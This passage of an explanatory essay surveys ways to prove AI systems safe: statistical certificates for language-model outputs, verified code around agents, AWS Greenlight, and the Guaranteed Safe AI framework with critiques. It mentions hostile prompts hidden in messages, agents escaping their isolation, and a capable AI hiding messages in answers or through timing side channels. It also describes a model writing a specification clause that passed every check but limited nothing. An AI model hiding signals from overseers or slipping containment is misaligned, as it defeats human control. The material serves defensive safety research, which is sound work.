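In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on adversarial prompts. They called a prompt risky if it was certain that the model would break the rule more than 10% of the time, and safe if it was certain that it wouldn't. For toxic language, BEAVER classified 279 of 300 prompts as risky for Llama 3.3 70B and one as safe, and couldn't settle the other 20. A sampling method with the same computing budget identified only 34 risky prompts.

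Wadhwa et al. used these results to calculate how common risky prompts are in the whole distribution. They found with 95% confidence that, for each of the five models, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts about email addresses were risky. The bound for each prompt is exact, and only the generalization from 300 prompts to the whole distribution is statistical.

BEAVER is much better at proving that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. A prompt classed as "safe" can still produce a toxic reply one time in ten. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of a non-toxic reply were 2.2% and 23.7%, so more than a fifth of the probability remained unexplored. Certifying a failure rate of one in a million would require exploring nearly all of it. The replies were at most 32 tokens long, about one or two sentences, and the number of possible replies grows very quickly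 with length.

The results depend on the checking program and on how the model picks its words. In the toxicity test, the checker was another neural network, so the bound applies to what that network classifies as toxic. Chaudhary and colleagues ran BEAVER inside Lumos and found that the model Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing an email address. But when they sampled one reply per prompt with the model's usual settings, the model kept the address private at least 94% of the time. The 24% figure covers every possible reply, weighted by the model's raw probabilities, while the usual settings can make unlikely replies even rarer.

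A certificate can also address whether a model stays on its intended subject. For a model meant to answer only health questions, for example, *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) sets a separate upper limit on the probability of each forbidden text. This is close to a context-specific proof. But the same bad advice can be worded in an enormous number of ways, and the tiny probabilities of each wording can add up to a large one.

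Chaudhary et al. argue that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantees anyone can get for real deployments of language models. This is plausible for the text a model writes, but the refund limit is a much stronger guarantee about the model's actions because it holds for every prompt.

### Replacing the network with verified code

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, suggest a way to avoid having to prove anything about the network. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they propose using a neural network to discover how to do a task, extracting the algorithm it learned, and rewriting it as ordinary code with a proof that the code meets its specification. People would then deploy the code instead of the network.

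The proposal relies on proofs being far easier to check than to find. A powerful AI could write both the code and the proof, and a small, simple program could check them. The AI would not need to be trustworthy, because a false proof would fail the check. People would still have to trust the checker and the specification.

Katz and colleagues use a tiny network as an illustration that also shows why extraction is attractive. It has two hidden ReLUs, but its output always equals its input. One way to build such a network is:

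$$y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x) = x$$

A verification tool might split this into cases, but someone who sees what the network does can replace it with a single instruction that returns x.

Extracting programs from neural networks has worked on small problems. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues trained small networks on 62 algorithmic tasks and tried to automatically turn what the networks had learned into Python programs. They succeeded on 32 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 couldn't solve by writing code directly. However, the tasks had short, exact algorithms, and the networks were tiny compared with a language model.

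Now that language models are good at programming, asking a model for verified code is often easier than extracting an algorithm from inside it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Tegmark and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write programs from formal specifications and prove them correct. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a verification language that finds much of each proof automatically, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, where the model has to supply more of the proof. Newer models probably do better.

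The specifications came with the problems, so these rates don't account for mistakes people and models make when writing specifications. A verified program can still do the wrong thing if its specification has the faults described in the last section.

Extracting a program from a network and proving it correct suits tasks such as sorting, arithmetic, route planning and tax calculations, because people can say exactly what a right answer is. It doesn't suit recognising a cat in a photograph. The network may rely on a vast number of small statistical clues with no short algorithm behind them, so the extracted program could be as long and as hard to understand as the network. Even if the program were readable, nobody has a formal definition of "cat" that would let them prove its answers right. Someone could still prove narrower properties, such as that the program always finishes or that making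 a picture slightly brighter never changes its answer.

Many tasks require both kinds of skill. A proof can guarantee that a chess program's moves are legal, but in practice it can't guarantee that they are the best ones. Verified code can calculate the shop's refunds, but the assistant still needs a network to read "the blue one arrived smashed" and work out which order the customer means.

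## Proving properties of the software around the model

When a customer writes "the blue one arrived smashed", the shop's model infers which order she means and outputs a refund request. Nobody can prove that it picked the right order. But the model only produces text, and ordinary software reads that text and carries out the request, so the shop can prove properties of that software instead. The proof assumes the model could output any text, and shows that the software still never performs a forbidden action. Melo et al.'s output filter used the same idea for text.

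This works only if everything the model does to the outside world passes through one interface, the action boundary. *Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) describes the arrangement as a box around the agent, with a single opening where software checks each request. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives the example of a shop that allows no refund above the purchase price and no more than one refund per order. The shop can then calculate the most it could lose, whatever instructions someone hides in a message. Brooker thinks alignment and careful prompting are valuable but can't make agents safe by themselves, because companies use agents for their ability to find their own way to a goal.

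### The invoice agent's daily limit

The invoice agent's limits (approved accounts only, £5,000 per payment, 20 payments a day) protect the company only if its payment program enforces them. The company can prove that the program does so.

Suppose the program keeps two numbers: n, the number of payments so far that day, and T, their total in pounds. Both are zero at midnight. When the agent asks to pay a pounds to account r, the program does the following:

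1. If r isn't on the list, or a isn't above 0 and at most 5,000, or n is already 20, it refuses the request and changes nothing.
2. Otherwise it adds 1 to n and a to T, and then sends the payment to the bank.

The claim to prove is that, after any series of requests:

$$n \le 20 \quad\text{and}\quad T \le 5000\,n$$

The proof is by induction. It shows that the claim is true at the start and that no single request can make it false.

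- At midnight n and T are both 0, so the claim holds.
- A refused request changes neither number, so the claim still holds.
- The program accepts a request only if n is at most 19, so the new count is at most 20. The amount is at most £5,000, so the new total satisfies:

$$T + a \;\le\; 5000\,n + 5000 \;=\; 5000\,(n+1)$$

The program either refuses or accepts each request, so the claim holds however many requests the agent makes, and T never exceeds 5,000 × 20 = 100,000. The proof uses no facts about the model.

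The proof is harder if the company counts payments over the previous 24 hours instead of since midnight, because old payments then drop out of the count. This adds a case to the induction, and the claim above is too weak to handle it. The claim allows two payments that total £10,000. If one of them were for £1 and dropped out, a single payment of £9,999 would remain, and the claim would be false. This can't happen, because the program would have refused a payment of £9,999, but the claim limits only the total, not each payment. The solution is to prove the stronger claim that every payment still in the count is at most £5,000, and to derive the limit on the total from that. Finding a claim strong enough to prove each step of the induction is often the hardest part of such a proof.

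The order of operations in step 2 also matters, because agents can make several requests at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports an AWS example in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive together under a $5,000 limit. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished when the rule runs, while a rule that adds up requested transfers stops the third. The invoice program avoids this problem because it counts each payment before sending it. But the induction also assumes that the program finishes one request before it starts the next, so engineers have to queue simultaneous requests.

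### A verified agent framework

Most agents run on a framework, which is software that calls a model in a loop and carries out its actions. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved safety properties of one such framework, and they believe they were the first to do so. They represent the model in Dafny as a procedure with no body, so Dafny has to allow for every action the procedure could return. It accepts the proof only if the framework behaves safely for all of them.

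The main theorem compares an abstract description of the framework, which is a simple set of rules for what may happen, with a concrete description of how the software works. For the invoice agent, the abstract description might contain only the number of payments so far, while the concrete one contains a log with the date, payee and reference of each payment. The two match when that number equals the number of entries in the log.

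The theorem has four conditions:

- Under the abstract description, no sequence of actions ever breaks the safety policy.
- The two descriptions start in matching states.
- Whenever the software responds to an action, the abstract description allows a response to the same action that leads to a matching state.
- If the abstract response obeys the policy, so does the software's response.

If all four conditions hold, the software obeys the policy at every step, whichever actions the model chooses. The proof is again by induction. The two descriptions match at the start and still match after each step, so everything the software does has an abstract counterpart. The first condition ensures that the counterpart is safe, and the fourth ensures that the software is therefore safe too.

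Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow workflow is a network of steps, and each step outputs an action that determines which step runs next. The version they verified accepts four types of action. They proved that the agent reads files only inside its workspace folder, uses only tools on an approved list, and stops after a set number of steps.

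Language models wrote the specification and the proof in a seven-stage process. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 did most of the writing. While writing the safety property, the model had no access to the framework's code. This keeps it from copying the code's mistakes into the specification, which the models in Wang and colleagues' study sometimes did.

Before the final proof, three checks screened for bad specifications. The first confirmed that Dafny could read the files. The second removed most of the proof's content, and the third added a plausible mistake to it. Dafny had to reject both altered versions, because a specification that a stripped or faulty proof can satisfy is too weak.

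The study covered two workflows, one that reads files and one that looks up documents before answering. Moon and Varshney ran the process four times in total to compare it with and without the barrier. Every path through both workflows passed the three checks, and Dafny completed every proof in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. Removing the barrier raised token use by 25% to 56%, because the model also had to read the code.

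In the document workflow without the barrier, however, one clause of the specification passed every check but constrained nothing. The process started from a fixed template with lists of tool calls and approved tools, but the sensitive action in this workflow was reading a document. The model identified that the template had no place for documents and left the list of tool calls permanently empty. The clause "every tool call is on the approved list" was true only because that list was empty, and no part of the proof limited which documents the agent could read.

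With the barrier, the model used the list of tool calls to represent documents. The clause then did limit what the agent could read, although anyone reviewing the specification would have to know that "tool calls" meant documents. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that each list can contain at least one item. This would serve the same purpose as running a genuine £200 invoice through the payment system.

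### The trusted base

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold in practice but that the proof doesn't establish. For PocketFlow, it includes the safety policy, the definitions that match the two descriptions, and Dafny's verifier and compiler. It also includes a small amount of code that turns the model's raw output into one of the four types of action. The model, its training and its prompts aren't in the trusted base.

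The proof also assumes that every effect the agent has on the outside world passes through the action boundary. Moon and Varshney call this effect exclusivity. If the agent's code can open a network connection directly, the theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover what the agent sends. The theorem also doesn't cover faults in the operating system or hardware. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, which restricts what the whole program can reach.

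AWS's commercial system relies on the same assumption. AWS says its policies apply to all tool traffic through its gateway, and Brooker explains that the surrounding system stops the agent from sending network traffic anywhere else. He adds that the tools must not have unexpected side effects. If the invoice company's payment tool also updated suppliers' bank details, for example, limiting payments wouldn't be enough.

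The program that runs can also differ from the concrete description. Dafny's compiler turns the verified code into Python, but the proof doesn't cover timing or simultaneous requests, which caused the problem with the three transfers. Moon and Varshney tested the compiled program on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted ones. This is useful evidence that the compiled program works as intended, but it doesn't prove it.

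They argue that, unlike alignment training, this kind of guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable. That is true of the theorem, which already covers every possible action. But a more capable model is more likely to find a mistake in the trusted base, so the practical protection can still weaken. Moon and Varshney reply that such mistakes are in ordinary code, where engineers can find and fix them. I find this persuasive for a 100-line framework, but less so for the operating system beneath it.

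### AWS Greenlight

AWS announced Greenlight, a service for controlling agents, at its annual conference in December 2026 and offers it as a preview. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), Greenlight blocks every tool and network destination until the customer allows it. A language model drafts rules from material the customer picks, such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls.

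Greenlight then translates the rules into logic and analyses them before the agent runs. It checks for contradictory rules and for ways the agent could reach anything outside its approved access. Before approving a new rule, customers can see which past calls it would have blocked. Once the agent is running, software outside it compares each tool call with the approved rules and blocks any call that breaks them.

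AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, made very strong claims for the service, telling customers there is "no chance of misinterpretation" and that agents cannot break a "specified rule", according to ITWeb. TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* quotes the company's announcement as saying that customers can trust agents with "even high-stakes tasks".

Shawn Bice, AWS's vice president of AI services, was more careful in an interview reported in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, where he said the proof applies only to the policies and system that the customer has specified and modelled. He also called Greenlight one tool among several and said there was no single solution to AI safety. UA.News' *AWS launches Greenlight service for controlling AI agents* similarly reports his claim that the service can check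 all combinations of actions "within a specified model".

The two accounts are compatible if a "specified rule" means the finished formal rule. But "no chance of misinterpretation" can't be true of the whole process, because a language model drafts the rules from ordinary documents and may misread them. AWS acknowledges this problem in *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, its guide to a related tool. Software can confirm that a translated rule is well formed and refers to real tools, but a person has to judge whether it means what its author intended. For example, "no more than three transfers per hour" could apply to each caller or to each account.

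The guide also lists rules that the tool can't enforce. One is "Act in the customer's best financial interest", because it doesn't refer to any particular action. Another is a daily limit across several sessions, because the tool checks only the history of the current session. If the invoice company started a new session for each invoice, it would need to keep the payment count in its own payment program.

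Rules about running totals raise another difficulty. AWS's older rule language, Cedar, evaluates each request separately, so it can't limit the number of payments in a day. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, which adds rules about what the agent has already done. But InfoQ reports that AWS's formal analysis tools don't work on these rules, so at that point a customer could enforce a limit of 20 payments but couldn't use those tools to analyse it. It is unclear from the press coverage of Greenlight whether AWS has since solved this.

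Garman also used arithmetic to show why customers need the service. If an agent makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps, the probability that it completes 1,000 steps without one is 0.999^1000, or about 37% (he said about 35%). But Greenlight can stop only mistakes that break a rule. For example, the invoice agent could pay £3,000 to the wrong approved supplier and stay within every limit. And when Greenlight blocks a bad call, it prevents the harm but doesn't complete the task.

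Bice's airline example has a similar problem. He suggested making "never leave a passenger stranded" a rule instead of an instruction to the model. Software can block the agent from canceling a ticket until the passenger has a new one, but it can't make the agent find a new flight. If a storm cancels the original flight and the agent does nothing, the passenger is stranded even though the agent never made a forbidden call. AWS plans to extend Dogwood to rules about what must eventually happen, according to InfoQ, but blocking actions alone can't enforce such rules.

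Delta Air Lines and the mortgage-technology company LoanLogics are among the businesses that plan to use Greenlight. The launch coverage cited here reports no independent tests of it.

### The falling cost of proof

Proofs about ordinary software used to take an enormous amount of work. The best-known early success was seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls what every other program can reach). In 2009 Gerwin Klein and his colleagues in Australia published a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code met their specification. The work took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into tools and methods that others could reuse. Even excluding those nine years, the team verified only about 800 lines per person-year. The proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

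DARPA, the US military's research agency, then tried the approach on vehicles in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). In one trial, professional hackers started with access to part of the computer system on an unmanned helicopter that used seL4, but failed to break out of that part and disrupt the flight. This resembles putting an agent in a box, because the engineers assumed that one component was hostile and relied on verified software to contain it.

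AI has made some of this work much faster. In November 2026, Google DeepMind used a system called AlphaProof Code to verify parts of the protocol that encrypts messages in the app Signal. The project took four weeks, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica. The researchers found no new vulnerabilities. When they ran the system on older versions with known flaws, it found the flaws and showed that the proof couldn't succeed while they were present, which is good evidence that the specification wasn't empty.

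Four weeks and 20 person-years aren't directly comparable, though. DeepMind verified only part of the app and built on earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation, with people reviewing the work at key stages. It also hasn't disclosed the cost. Moon and Varshney's proofs were quick too, but they covered a tiny framework.

Making proofs easier to produce could also shrink the trusted base. CRN's *AWS re:Invent 2025* reports, for example, that AWS has applied formal verification to the software that keeps different customers' workloads apart. That software runs below the action boundary, at a layer where Moon and Varshney's proof relies on unverified software.

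Deciding what to prove is still slow. When Computertrends asked Bice how long it takes to turn a company's policies into rules for agents, he declined to give a general estimate. Legal and finance departments may want incompatible things. Greenlight can detect the conflict, but people have to resolve it.

### Narrow actions and useful agents

The invoice agent is easy to make safe because it can do so little. It can't pay a bill from a new supplier, or a £7,000 bill from an existing one. The company could let the agent ask a manager for approval, but that would take the manager's time. In Expansión's *Limitar los agentes de IA los haría inservibles* (2026), AWS's marketing chief, Julia White, says many companies already have staff check their agents' work, which removes part of the benefit.

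At the other extreme, the company could give the agent a general command line on a computer with access to the company's bank account. The action boundary would then have one type of action, "run this command", and the command could be any program. By Rice's theorem, no checker can correctly decide for every program whether running it would break the payment limits. Moon and Varshney accept that their method can guarantee almost nothing about an agent with a general command line, and conclude that safety depends on how narrowly the framework's designers restrict the set of actions.

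AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a system in which agents write scripts in a language that has no built-in access to the computer. A script can read a log or restart a service only through operations that the system provides. The agent can combine these operations freely but can't add new ones. The system checks each operation against a policy when the script requests it, so it doesn't have to predict what the whole script will do, and Rice's theorem isn't an obstacle.

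An agent that is strictly limited in one respect can still have broad freedom in another. For example, the company could give the agent a full command line on an isolated computer whose only connection to the outside is the payment program. The agent could write and run any software it needed to read invoices, and the £100,000 limit would still hold, because every payment would pass through the same few lines of code. However, the company couldn't prove much about what happens to the files on that computer, and the limit would depend on the isolation, which failed in several AI systems in 2026.

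Free text is harder to limit in this way. Suppose the agent also emails suppliers. The company can prove that the agent writes only to approved addresses and sends at most 50 emails a day, but it can't prove much about what people will do in response. If the agent mistakenly promises a supplier a £200,000 order, the supplier may start buying materials, and a payment limit won't prevent the resulting dispute.

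## Proving safety in the physical and social world

A company can prove that its payment program never exceeds a spending limit by examining the program, because the harm it wants to prevent is something the program does. Proving that a car won't hit anyone is harder. The car's software controls only the steering and the brakes, and a brake pressure that stops the car in time on a dry road may not do so on ice. The proof therefore also needs a world model, which is a description of the road, the brakes and the people.

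David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 co-authors made a world model central to their 2024 proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They observe that without one, engineers can prove only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, but people usually care about outcomes.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

The proposal has three components and allows the AI itself to remain a black box. The world model predicts how the AI's outputs would affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes how far the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, and produces evidence that others can check.

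Each component can be more or less rigorous, and the paper grades the options:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Human judges follow their intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
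| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with neural networks standing in for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification covers every possible world | Rules that AI writes and people audit | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
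| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | A proven upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

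The levels rank how much safety each option would provide if it worked, and a high level may be impossible to achieve. Nobody has a level 7 specification, for example, because it would amount to a written definition of perfect alignment. Dalrymple and his co-authors think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The invoice agent's payment limit is close to level 5 for the world model, because the limit holds no matter what suppliers and criminals do, and it needs only a level 3 specification.

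Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan for a British research programme, gives an example of a specification that does need a world model. In simplified form:

$$P\big(\text{someone is harmed with the AI in control who would be unharmed if it did nothing}\big) < 10^{-4}$$

To check this, the verifier has to run the world model twice under the same circumstances, once with the AI acting and once with it idle. Someone also has to define "harmed" in the model's terms. The comparison keeps the AI from being blamed for accidents that would have happened anyway, but an AI that never acts passes automatically. An idle power grid controller would meet the specification even if its inaction led to a blackout, so engineers need a separate performance requirement. The formula also treats harm to one person and harm to a thousand as the same event.

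### What a wrong model does to the guarantee

Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is at most ε if the world model is right, and the probability that the model is wrong is at most δ. In the worst case, a wrong model always leads to harm, so:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm, model right}) + P(\text{harm, model wrong}) \;\le\; \varepsilon + \delta$$

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the bound is 0.000001 + 0.01, or about 1%. Because δ is so much larger than ε, the bound depends almost entirely on the quality of the world model. Halving δ would cut the bound to about 0.5%, while making the proof a thousand times stronger would barely change it.

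The real risk may be much lower than the bound, because many errors in a model are harmless. A car is no more dangerous if its map puts a distant lamp-post ten centimetres too far left. But justifying a lower figure requires evidence about which errors matter.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes a similar calculation for a system that acts in steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the system stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a controller that acts once a second, with a model that is wrong at one step in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 90% after 1,000 seconds but below 0.02% after a day. This is again a worst case in which any error breaks the specification.

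Mathematics doesn't supply the value of δ. Dalrymple and his co-authors suggest including uncertainty in the world model. For example, engineers could write three models of how other drivers brake and prove that the car is safe under all of them. The proof then holds whichever of the three is right, but δ still has to cover the possibility that all three are wrong.

A capable AI can also make δ larger. Suppose one kind of overtaking saves time, and the model wrongly predicts that it is safe. A planner that searches through a million possible routes will probably find this manoeuvre and use it often. The model may then be wrong much more often on the plans the AI picks than on the ordinary driving engineers used to test it. The paper similarly warns that a specification may track harm well in normal situations but stop doing so once an AI optimises for it.

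### A car that can be proved safe

David Manheim outlines an argument for a provably safe car in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*. He starts with verified software such as an operating-system kernel, then adds sensors with measured failure rates, then models of physics and traffic. The resulting claim is that if the models hold, the probability of a crash is below some limit.

A calculation for one simple hazard, a stationary obstacle in the lane, shows what such a proof involves. Suppose the car travels at v = 20 metres per second (72 km/h), takes t = 0.5 seconds to react, and then slows by at least b = 6 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is at most:

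$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2b} \;=\; 20 \times 0.5 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 6} \;\approx\; 43.3 \text{ metres}$$

The car has only its vision system's estimate of the distance to the obstacle. If that estimate is never off by more than 5 metres, the car can brake when the estimate falls to 49 metres. The true distance is then at least 44 metres, so the car stops in time.

This proof requires no analysis of the neural network that processes the images, but it assumes that the network stays within its 5-metre margin and that the brakes work as described. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second, and the car would then need 210 metres.

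Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues developed a way to prove that a vehicle is safe even when its perception is imperfect. They first assume that the vehicle would be safe if it perceived its surroundings perfectly. They then work out a range of perception errors, which they call a perception contract, and prove that the vehicle stays safe as long as its errors remain within that range. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that they have used this method to prove the safety of lane-keeping in cars and of landing systems for autonomous aircraft.

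Mitra offers only a statistical guarantee that the network stays within it. Under the rule from the section on neural networks, 3,000 independent test landings without a violation would support a violation rate below about 1 in 1,000 per landing. In the ε + δ bound, the proof makes ε zero, but δ is still about 1 in 1,000. Test landings in clear weather would also provide little evidence about landings in fog.

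By early 2024, the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method for landing drones on aircraft carriers. Boeing had seen better runway alignment with it in simulations and planned to use it on an experimental aircraft later that year. Boeing's chief AI technologist, Dragos Margineantu, told Nautilus that one of the biggest challenges would be measuring how uncertain their own estimates were.

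A city street is much less predictable than a runway. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives an example for self-driving cars in which the world model is a set of traffic scenarios, each describing the weather, the road, and how other people behave. Within these scenarios, the car must follow a full rulebook that ranks some rules above others. Outside them, a backup system follows a smaller set of safety rules.

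Toddlers are difficult for any such model. To cover them fully, engineers could assume that a child may run at up to 2 metres per second in any direction at any time. A child standing a metre from the lane could then be in front of the car within half a second, before it has begun to brake. To guarantee never hitting a child, the car would have to slow almost to a standstill every time it passed one. If engineers instead assumed that children stay on the pavement, the car could drive normally, but sooner or later a child would step into the road.

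### Models that are sound but not exact

Critics of the framework doubt that any world model can support such guarantees. Andrew Dickson argues that the proofs will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally checked its onboard software for internal faults, but nobody had proved anything about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions.

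In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people worked directly on threat modelling, asking what could go wrong and why they expect it would or wouldn't.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, replied to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She agrees that the guarantees concern a model and that no model is perfect, but argues that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model might predict only that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the temperature always does, everything engineers prove from that prediction holds, even though the model doesn't specify whether the temperature will be 20 degrees or 45.

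Civil engineering offers some support for this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory has since reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this by estimating loads and allowing generous margins, without simulating every atom in a bridge. However, these methods don't prove that a bridge will stand, and an AI system, unlike a bridge, could search for weaknesses in its designers' calculations.

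The hard part is finding a model that is both sound and useful. A model in which a toddler may run in any direction is sound, but it makes driving nearly impossible. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound models strong enough to be useful are feasible. He may be right about complicated physical systems, but his claim is too general. Mitra's lane-keeping proof is a counterexample as long as the perception errors stay within the assumed range, though keeping a car in its lane is a much smaller task than driving it.

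The disagreement is sharpest over DNA synthesis machines, which make DNA to order and could be used to make a dangerous virus. Hatfield-Dodds understood one proposal as requiring these machines to prove that each piece of DNA was safe for humans, which he said would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann replies that a virus can't infect anyone if it can't enter human cells, so it would be enough to model how each protein the virus can make interacts with each protein on the surface of those cells, without predicting the whole course of an infection.

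This is a much smaller calculation than simulating a human body, but Ammann accepts that it is too hard for current science. Requiring such a proof would also rule out some useful gene therapies, which need to get into cells. And the proof would not show that the DNA is safe for humans, because DNA can do harm in ways other than infection.

Steve Omohundro, who made the original proposal with Tegmark, says they meant a board of biosafety experts, not the machine, to decide which DNA is safe. The board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. This is far easier, because the machine needs no model of the human body and only has to compare each order with the list, as the invoice agent's payment program does with bank accounts. But the proof would no longer show that the DNA is harmless, which would depend on the board's judgment. A researcher who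 needed a new sequence would also have to wait for approval.

Dalrymple and his co-authors also argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They write that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system behaves safely, then presumably nobody can ensure it at all. That claim is plausible only if "ensure" means "prove". A car with a good general understanding of the road might brake for a kangaroo even if no proof of its safety accounted for kangaroos.

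### Starting conditions, arithmetic and the machine itself

Even a perfect model needs facts to start from. Dickson argues that a proof about the physical world would require detailed measurements of everything relevant, including people's bodies, and that nobody can collect them. The framework paper acknowledges part of this in a footnote. Physics alone can't establish whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that people have to discover by observation.

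Ammann replies that complete measurements are necessary only for exact predictions. For example, the braking calculation holds as long as the road has enough grip for the assumed braking, even if nobody knows the exact grip. This is easier to show, but someone still needs evidence that the grip is sufficient on every road the car uses, and a single patch of ice would make the assumption false.

Dickson also expects the guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann answers that short periods can be enough if the system has a simple backup. In a self-driving car, an advanced program drives, and before each step, software checks that the backup could still bring the car to a safe stop after the next two steps. If it couldn't, the backup takes over immediately. The engineers therefore never have to predict where the advanced program will drive the car in the next hour. This works well for a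 car because it can usually stop, but an aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup has to be able to land it.

Another problem is rounding, which already limited the proofs about collision-avoidance networks. If a proof that ignores rounding shows that a network's output never exceeds 1.5, the running network may still produce 1.5000001 when its output comes very close to that limit. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that conclusions that ignore rounding are irrelevant, and that even a language model with only a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools.

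Ammann mostly agrees about large models. The guarantees she has in mind don't come from analysing a language model's parameters, and she expects any neural network inside the world model to be small. This answers the objection about size but not the one about rounding, because the car's controller also runs on a computer. Engineers can deal with rounding by proving a limit on the total error and leaving a safety margin larger than that limit. Dalrymple also listed software that would turn a verified network into a program that closely follows the verified mathematics, but only as an optional, more ambitious goal.

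Finally, a buyer has to know that the proof describes the machine they are buying. Dickson argues that this would take intensive and continuous physical inspection, because the machine might contain manufacturing defects or a backdoor. He thinks such inspection is impossible for a chatbot on the internet, whose users can't see what is running. Ammann proposes cryptographic signatures that tie a proof to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. Her 2026 plan for the British programme still lists, among its open challenges, how someone who didn't produce a proof can know that it applies to the system in question.

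### People as part of the surroundings

A world model sometimes has to include people, who are harder to model than brakes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* expresses doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand. It therefore suggests listing a range of things each person might do and proving that the system is safe for all of them. The model of the toddler does this, and it shows how much less useful the method can make a system.

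A large group of people can be easier to predict than one person. Nobody can say when a particular household will boil a kettle, but the total electricity demand of a million households follows a fairly regular pattern. This is one reason advocates of the framework prefer to apply it to power grids and supply chains rather than conversations. The pattern can still break when many people react to the same event, such as a storm warning.

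Safety is much harder to prove for conversation. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, engineers would need a model of what each user will do with the advice. The framework paper considers a different rule, that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful. This avoids predicting what users will do, but it would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

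A highly capable AI might also hide a message to people inside a legitimate answer. Ammann suggests accepting an answer only if it comes with a proof that it is the only correct one. The AI could then either give that answer or refuse, so its choice would carry at most one bit of information. A commenter on her reply pointed out that the AI could still send signals through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses. More importantly, very few requests have a single correct answer. Unlike "What is 17 times 23?", a request such as "Write to the supplier about the late delivery" can be answered correctly in many ways.

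Another commenter asked how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology. The commenter also asked what share of economically valuable work the method would cover if developers used such AIs only for problems with provably unique answers. Nobody in the discussion estimated that share.

### What the two sides concede

Ammann thinks the framework suits areas that science already understands well and that aren't dominated by chaotic behaviour. She doesn't consider it a promising way to build safe chatbots. She writes that it doesn't guarantee "100% safety" and isn't meant to shape the goals of an advanced AI, but she defends it as a worthwhile investment that may fail.

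The critics see value in formal methods. Hatfield-Dodds favours verified software and wants formal verification to be used alongside other methods. He attended the workshop where the paper was drafted and was offered co-authorship. He also calls it an excellent idea to monitor systems while they run, but adds that monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. That remark is unfair to the framework, because its guarantees hold only while its model of the world is accurate, and monitoring can show when it isn't. Dickson expects formal verification to keep improving cars and drones, but not to prove that they will never crash.

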